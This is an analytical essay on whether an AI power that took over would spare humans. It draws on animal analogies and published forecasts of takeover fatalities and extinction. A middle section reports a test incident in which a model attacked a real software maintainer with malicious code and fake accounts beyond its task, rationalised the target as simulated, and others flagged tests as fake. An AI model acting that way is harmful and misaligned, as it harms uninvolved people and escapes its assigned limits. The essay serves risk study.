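In her view, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what to clean or promise to pay it, and an ant may not be able to remember a deal for five minutes. Even a simple agreement would help both sides. If ants understood that leaving the kitchen would get them a plate of honey in the garden, people would poison fewer of them. AI systems can already talk to people, so this barrier wouldn't exist between them.

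Dam projects support her on this point. China moved more than a million people for the Three Gorges reservoir. Many lost homes and land they wanted to keep, but they had warning and most got some compensation, while the ants on the same hillsides got neither. An AI power that wanted a valley could tell people to leave, and it might have a selfish reason to do so if moving them was easier than dealing with their resistance.

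#### What human work would be worth

The main objection is that an AI power could do people's work itself. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably do everything humans do eventually, and that people would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. But she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some specialized jobs for a while.

Economists argue that trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because the surgeon's time is worth more in the operating room. By the same logic, an AI power with limited computers might leave some tasks to people.

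That doesn't guarantee people could live on what they earned. An AI power would gain from keeping a worker only if the work was worth more than the land and energy the worker used. The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and the human body runs on about 100 watts. Solar panels on the same plot could produce around 30,000 watts on average, allowing for night, clouds and gaps between the panels. That would run about twenty of the chips used in AI data centers, including their cooling. To justify using the plot, a person would have to do more valuable work than all twenty chips. Some people might manage that for a time, but horses stopped being worth the land that fed them once farmers could buy tractors. If land was so plentiful that the AI power had no other use for the plot, people could farm it even if they had nothing to sell.

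Communication would let humans bargain with an AI power in a way that ants can't bargain with people, but it would also let the AI power use threats to extort labor from humans. Grace doesn't discuss this drawback. People can't force ants to clean pipes partly because they can't threaten them. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, which made it easier to force them to work.

### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference in nature

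Very unequal creatures can get along through trade, an arrangement biologists call mutualism. Bees pollinate crops, so people keep hives and worry when bees die. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents close to their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. In other cases, the creatures avoid each other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, or the stronger one ignores the weaker, as people ignore most plankton.

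Some optimists argue from examples like these that a powerful AI probably wouldn't wipe people out. Extermination seems rare compared with mutualism, avoidance and indifference. Greater ability makes it easier to kill a rival, but also easier to work with or avoid one. So an AI's abilities alone give no reason to expect it to kill people.

The second half of this argument is partly right. If people had a machine that could kill every jellyfish, they might use a small version to clear a few beaches and leave the rest alone. Killing also takes more effort toward the end, because the last survivors are hard to find. But killing and avoiding could both get easier at different rates. An AI power would also have to keep avoiding people year after year, whereas it would have to exterminate them only once.

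Counting examples from nature is less convincing, because the answer depends on which creatures are included. People ignore plankton largely because they live in the ocean and are too small to get in the way. Humans are big, live on land and use a lot of it.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff uses the arrival of a much more capable species as one of several historical comparisons for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He estimates that such a species drives between zero and 67% of other species extinct over fifty years, depending on which cases he uses and how he adjusts them. The cases include the extinctions of large animals soon after humans reached new lands. He concludes that the more people rely on the comparison with animals, the more they should worry about AI, but warns that biological causes of extinction may differ from anything AI would do.

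### When people are a threat

Unlike ants, humans might build a rival to an AI power, which Nate Soares considers a reason for an AI to get rid of them. Humans could also cut cables, blow up power lines or help an enemy. Even an AI power that gave no weight to human welfare would have to take these threats into account, and it might then become hostile. In that case, how people have treated wolves would be a better guide to its behavior than how they have treated ants.

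People could become a threat to an AI power because they had been in its way. In Pakistan, leopards that had lost their wild prey took livestock instead, and herders killed them. Hungry farmers who had lost their land to an AI power's mines might similarly raid its warehouses or tap its power lines, and an AI power that had at first ignored them could end up hunting them.

Being dangerous can also offer protection. Hikers walk around a hornets' nest, and large armies have often given up on places where a much weaker population kept fighting. If human sabotage did enough damage, an AI power might prefer to make a deal. But a small threat isn't worth a deal, and a very large one may be worth almost any losses to eliminate.

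Unlike wolves, which can't promise to leave sheep alone, people can surrender, hand over their weapons and let the other side inspect their factories. Soares expects that it would be easier for an AI to remove people than to watch them forever, but that isn't obvious. Computers can watch things with little effort, and only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips, so an AI power could seize those factories and leave rice farmers alone. However, people would still know how the chips had worked and might try to make them again a generation later, so the AI would have to keep watching.

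A war between AI powers would make such restraint less likely. Each side would have reason to attack the power stations and chip factories that supplied the other. In the early stages, humans would probably still be running many of these sites, so unlike deer, they would be contributing to one side's war effort.

People would probably be most dangerous to an AI power while it was still weak, which is also when it would need them most. Later, it might no longer need them or have reason to fear them. The comparison with ants fits this later period best, but people would first have to survive the earlier period.

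### Machines made by people

People make AI systems, whereas ants had no part in making humans. Companies train these systems on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust them to be useful to customers. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2006 that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, but that was long before companies began to build AI this way.

A system that can predict what people write must have learned a lot about what they care about, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI power would be purely indifferent to people. But it could know all this and not care, as a con artist does. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and human purposes include winning wars. An AI power might be loyal to the government that built it and hostile to everyone else, which would be worse for many people than indifference.

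#### What if the AI tried to help?

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a more hopeful case, in which ants have somehow made humans serve them. He describes the result through seven short fictional memoirs by those humans. He asks whether the ants would be pleased, and sets aside whether they could do it.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when a sickness destroys the colonies. In the second, humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed more of them on farms and release them next to anthills. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance because they have no concept of a farm.

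The ants do little better when they set stricter limits on humans. In one memoir, humans understand the fungus that is killing the colonies but may only give the ants information. The humans can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infection. In another, humans may act only in ways that ants would recognize. They steer sick ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

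In the sixth memoir, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, much like a well-funded nature reserve, and humans fill other planets with laboratories that work to keep it safe. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them away at nearly the speed of light.

Conitzer concludes that it may be very hard to give useful instructions to an AI that is as far above people as people are above ants, even if it wants to obey. He admits the analogy fails badly in some ways, since AI is "of our own creation". He also suspects many researchers have a smaller gap in mind. An AI might be far faster than people, or much better at engineering, and still fail to grasp some things that people understand.

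Grace would probably worry less about the gap in understanding. She points out that two parties can make a useful deal without sharing all their ideas, and that "go over there and we won't kill you" would do ants a lot of good. Her view is compatible with Conitzer's. Humans could explain to almost any AI that they need breathable air and farmland, which might be enough to keep them alive. Conitzer's problem arises when the AI has to choose among possibilities that people can't imagine, so nobody can tell it which ones people would prefer.

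### How present AI systems treat bystanders

Researchers can already test whether AI systems give any weight to people who have nothing to do with their task. The best-known case, which began by accident, was in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a challenge that involved breaking into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to the company's own model, Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times.

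In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish its task and treated the maintainer's project as a way to do so.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation where the model could do no harm. Before letting it continue from a summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they instead asked it directly, with about four additions it answered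 more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task.

This looks like indifference, because the model's answers about harm had no effect on what it did. But Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated, and an agent that didn't care whether the maintainer was real would seem to have no need for excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's excuses motivated reasoning and suspect they come from training that rewards models for finishing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect, and what a model writes while working may not show why it acts.

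A direct order not to attack reduced attacks much more than facts about the victim did. When the researchers also added a section with this order, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This is somewhat reassuring for an ordinary product, though 3 is still too many. It is less reassuring for an AI power, which by definition can act without human consent and might have nobody to give it such an order.

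The team then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. Among OpenAI's models, however, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Both trends are hard to interpret. Anthropic's later models were much more likely to suspect they were being tested, which may be the only reason they were more careful. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fake, and it might act differently if it thought the targets were real. The attacks were still outside its assigned task.

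One incident is weak evidence of how AI systems generally treat people, and weaker evidence of how an AI power would. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off safeguards that come with the public versions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. All the follow-up tests also involved hacking, where the model's assigned task is to attack things.

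Such behavior also seems to be rare across the wider range of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from testing and training. The search found four cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems, and nothing else as severe. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had been told they had no internet access. But in most of the records, the model probably had no opportunity to harm an outsider, so the low count is weak evidence of how models behave when they have one.

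## What indifference predicts for human survival and numbers

Researchers can't test how many people an AI power would leave alive, so the published forecasts are guesses backed by arguments. The forecasts are hard to compare because some people use AI "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) makes this point and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

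*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction as a claim that needs its own evidence. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People live all over the world, and some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others, so anyone who predicts extinction has to identify something that would also reach the survivors. Humanity could also permanently lose control of its future while remaining numerous and even prosperous. White-tailed deer are in roughly that position today, since they are thriving but have no control over where people build roads.

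### Greenblatt's three causes of death

The most detailed forecast is *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He assumes that AI systems working against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. On that assumption, he guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die, averaged over the possible outcomes, and that the chance of human extinction within 300 years is about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

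Greenblatt separates three causes of death. The first is the rapid growth of factories, mines and power plants run by AI systems, which could kill people by wrecking the climate or using up the living world for energy and materials. The second is the takeover itself, because killing many people might help the AI systems win or stay in power. The third is that the systems might want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that he counts it as death. They could acquire this wish in training, where humans are a constant subject.

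| Cause | Effect short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the extinction cases | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to his total. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half. So about half of the deaths he expects would happen in futures where humanity survives.

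In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

### How much a little concern would achieve

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a completely indifferent AI power would kill everyone if it had no outside reason to spare them. His estimates are lower because he doubts the indifference would be complete. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a small reason to keep people alive. They might care slightly themselves, or expect a reward from someone else who cares, such as an alien civilization they might meet. He puts the chance that a small reason would be enough at about 80%. Multiplying the two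 gives about a 70% chance that such a reason would exist and be enough.

A small reason could be enough for an AI to spare people because doing so would take so little of its resources, perhaps only a trillionth by Christiano's lowest guess. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He says most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well.

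Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as letting people live. Dogs are a fair example. People bred the qualities they liked in wolves into a new animal, which they keep in great numbers, but they hunted wolves as vermin.

One of Greenblatt's readers made a different objection. Even if an AI had to give up only a billionth of everything it could reach to spare the Earth, that billionth might be an entire galaxy, and the AI might prefer the galaxy. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples doesn't spend 1% of their fruit money on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a small fixed share of its resources, however much it could do with that share.

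Humanity as a whole behaves a little like this, spending about 0.2% of its output on conserving nature. But a few people care a great deal about nature and many hardly care at all, so the total isn't good evidence that a single mind with one set of goals would set aside a small share for something it barely valued. Another reader, on Redwood Research's site, put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15%.

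Greenblatt concedes that people and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities that take few resources, which fits the chronic underfunding of bird conservation. He thinks AI systems running a huge industrial expansion might do better. He also points out that they could keep people alive in shelters while boiling the oceans. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, while leaving the Earth intact might delay it by up to a year. An AI power that wanted to satisfy a weak preference for keeping people alive with the least delay might therefore choose the shelters.

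Christiano estimates a chance of about 50% that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, whereas Greenblatt's similar figure is the average share of people who would die. Christiano puts less weight on pure indifference as a reason for humanity to die than on wars between AI systems, weak systems that kill people in order to win, and AI systems with goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data center.

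### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who has written a response to Greenblatt, gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. The other 8% covers everything in between.

These figures cover all futures with superintelligence, whether or not it takes over. If it does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. His numbers are consistent if the chance of a takeover is about 37% (his 29% plus his 8%) and about half of humanity dies, on average, in the middle cases. On that reading, people stay in control in almost all the futures with few deaths.

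Levin argues that people would fight rather than let industry heat the oceans, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He also expects armies, hospitals and power grids to keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths would rise suddenly. An AI whose abilities were growing exponentially would soon pass the level where it could kill half of humanity but no more. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

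But people are spread over every continent, unlike the passengers on an airliner, who are all in the same crash. Many animal populations also declined steeply but survived, including African elephants and Gorongosa's buffalo. Hunters usually stopped when the last animals became too hard to find, or when somebody stopped them.

But elephants couldn't organize a resistance, so they are a weak test of Levin's argument. Wolves are a better test because people saw them as a threat and tried to exterminate them. People succeeded across Britain and much of western Europe, but wolves survived in places that were remote or where fewer people hunted them. An AI power might search such places much more thoroughly than people did.

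### Industry that kills everyone as a side effect

"Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways it could happen by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. The paper gives no probabilities and presents its scenarios as possibilities people can work to avoid.

In the unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce in 2030 and soon do nearly all valuable work. They also become the main consumers, so most industries come to serve machines. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines increases in some places. People protest, but they have almost no money or votes. Within a few years after farming ends as an industry, most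 of the remaining people have starved or died from other side effects.

The machines in this scenario don't have to dislike people, just as a soybean farmer doesn't have to dislike the birds that used to live in his field. But the scenario doesn't explain very well how farming would end almost everywhere at once. Machines would take sunny land near power lines long before they took a cloudy hillside, and hungry people would have good reason to farm the hillside. Pollution could reach them there, so it matters more to the argument for extinction than the solar panels do. The scenario also involves some hostility, because the machines kill violent protesters as pests.

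All of this also requires machines that can manage without people. Lo and Zhao (2026) explore that condition in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using a mathematical model in which AI systems compete to copy themselves. Some use part of their resources to help people, while others put everything into copying. Occasionally a shared failure disables many systems at once, and people help restore them.

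If AI systems need people to recover from failures, a shrinking human population leaves those systems more vulnerable. The number of AI systems then falls, and so does the harm they do. Under the model's assumptions, such systems can't drive the human population to zero. Once AI systems can restore themselves, that limit disappears, and human decline can cause further decline, because fewer people have less help to offer and AI systems gain less by treating them well.

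Lions at Gorongosa similarly declined along with their prey. But the model describes gradual changes in two populations. A real AI system that depended on people could still kill most of them in a single attack if it misjudged how much it needed them.

### A starting probability from extinct animals

Freitas-Groff's estimates of how often a more capable species drives others extinct vary so much partly because they depend on which species he counts alongside humans. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached their regions. He includes that figure, but he also divides it by eight to get about 6%, because there are eight living species of great ape and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate instead gives about 0.1%.

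The division makes sense if the question is what happens when any fairly clever new species appears. It makes less sense for an AI power, which by definition can take land without human consent. Gorillas have never had that kind of power over another species. The undivided figure has a different problem, because human hunters wanted many of those large animals for food and so were not indifferent to them.

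Freitas-Groff combines the animal cases with others, such as past inventions and faulty products, and puts the average chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2070 at 0.03% to 4%, depending on the method. His averages for AI control over the resources people now use are much higher, at 16% to 26%. Most wild species likewise lost much of their land without dying out. His extinction figures aren't conditional on an AI takeover, so they don't contradict Greenblatt's 25%.

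### One AI power that builds

An AI power with no rivals would mainly endanger people through habitat conversion, building on the land it wanted even where people lived. Those who escaped would crowd into places that might already be short of food, like deer moving into a neighboring forest. People could keep dying for years after construction stopped.

If the AI power took only part of the world, the wildlife record predicts that human numbers would fall greatly but that people would probably not go extinct. The evidence for this is fairly good. Clearing land has harmed wildlife on land more than anything else has, but widespread species that eat many kinds of food, as people do, have usually survived it.

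The record offers little guidance about an AI power that keeps growing. People took thousands of years to alter three-quarters of the world's land, which left time for some of them to notice that animals were disappearing and to object. An industry that covered 1% of the land and doubled every year would cover all of it in less than seven years. Long before then, it might make the air everywhere too hot or toxic for people.

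A weak preference for human survival would be most useful here, because an AI power with no rivals could safely wait. It would also gain little from destroying the living world. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning all the living matter on a square meter of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. If so, the AI power would gain that energy only once, though a completely indifferent one might still take it.

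### Several AI powers at war

In Africa's civil wars, hunting seems to have harmed large mammals more than bombs did. Machines don't need to hunt people for food, but those wars also ended much of the animals' protection, and a war between AI powers could similarly destroy what keeps people alive. Farms would lose fuel and fertilizer, and cities would lose electricity and clean water. In the Congo wars around 2000, disease and hunger killed far more people than the fighting did.

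The animal evidence suggests that human numbers would collapse in many places during a war between AI powers, even if neither side targeted people. This is moderately well supported. African parks lost animals even in wars that killed few people, but most of the data come from long civil wars in poor countries, whereas AI powers might fight a short war with much better weapons.

Christiano fears war mainly because sparing people could put a combatant at a disadvantage. Greenblatt likewise says slight concern for people would not be enough in an industrial race between AI systems that can't coordinate. The closest wildlife parallel is the wartime decision to drop protections for the Rice's whale, but that is a single case.

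No animal case shows what would happen in a war fought with weapons that affect the whole planet. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and sees no strong argument that the resulting nuclear winter would kill far more. But Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Their calculation assumes that countries stop trading food, and an AI power at war would have little reason to restart that trade.

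Automated weapons might also keep fighting after the people they were defending had died, whereas human armies have had to stop when they ran out of soldiers. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, governments program drone fleets to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Each response crosses another line, leaders can't call off the machines without looking weak, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

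### Several AI powers in a standoff

If rival AI powers avoided open war, the land between them might become a refuge like the Korean Demilitarized Zone, as long as the danger there deterred machines more than people. Such refuges might keep humans from going extinct, but they would probably be small and would not save most people alive. The Demilitarized Zone covers about 900 square kilometers. At the current world average of 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, it would feed roughly 450,000 people if all of it were cropland. Feeding 1% of humanity would take more than 180 zones of that size.

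The animal evidence is weakest for this case, because studies of such refuges have mostly measured forest or listed species rather than counted animals. The protection can also end quickly, as it did in Colombia. Nearly everyone would live outside the strip, on land that one of the AI powers controlled. They would face the same risk from construction there as under a single AI power, plus the danger that each side might hurry to keep up with the other.

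Several AI powers could help if one of them cared about people and protected those in its territory. But that power couldn't protect the air if the others ruined it. Greenblatt notes that if even some AI systems want a fast industrial expansion, the expansion will happen unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

Competing AI groups might also make a deal that harms people. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* predicts that they would cooperate to take power from humans. He points out that colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered other peoples.

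### An illustration of how many people might survive

A simple formula shows how the loss of land and damage to what remains would combine:

survivors = N × (1 − u) × q

N is the number of people alive beforehand, and u is the share of habitable land that machines take. The remaining land can support only a fraction q of the people it supported before, because of damage to the air, the climate and supplies such as fertilizer. The values below are illustrative, not a forecast.

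The world has about 8.3 billion people. If machines take 30% of the habitable land and the rest can support half as many people as before, about 2.9 billion people survive (8.3 billion × 0.7 × 0.5).

| Land taken (u) | Capacity left on the rest (q) | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 2.9 billion |
| 90% | 100% | 830 million |
| 90% | 50% | 415 million |
| 30% | 1% | 58 million |
| Any share | Almost none | Almost nobody |

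Even if the air stayed breathable, losing the factories that make synthetic nitrogen fertilizer could reduce q to about 0.5, because roughly half of the world's people eat food grown with that fertilizer. If q is close to zero, almost nobody survives, even if the machines occupy no land that people use. An AI power would have to build almost everywhere to kill everyone by taking land, but it could ruin the air from a much smaller area.

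The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. It assumes the world already has as many people as it can feed, although people waste a lot of food and feed much of their grain to livestock. Machines might also use deserts rather than farmland. The formula is too optimistic in other ways, because it leaves out deliberate killing and assumes that survivors can get to the food. In a real famine, many people could starve while a region with a surplus had no way to ship it to them.

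### Why a species can survive when most of its members die

A species can survive enormous losses. If 99% of people died, 83 million would remain, more than the population of France. Our distant ancestors probably numbered only in the tens of thousands for long periods.

Suppose people live in 100 isolated groups, and each has a 90% chance of dying out for reasons that don't affect the others. On average, 90% of people die. But everyone dies only if all 100 groups die out, and the chance of that is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Ants have this kind of protection, because a reservoir that drowns one colony doesn't affect a colony in another valley.

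The calculation changes if a single cause can kill every group. If there is a 90% chance that machines make the whole atmosphere unbreathable, the average share of people who die is still at least 90%, but the chance of extinction is also about 90%. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same share of people to die and still disagree widely about the chance of extinction.

The survival of the species would be little comfort to someone alive today if 99% of people died. The population might eventually recover, but at 2% growth a year, the 83 million survivors would need about 230 years to become 8.3 billion again, and they could do it only if the machines gave back the land.
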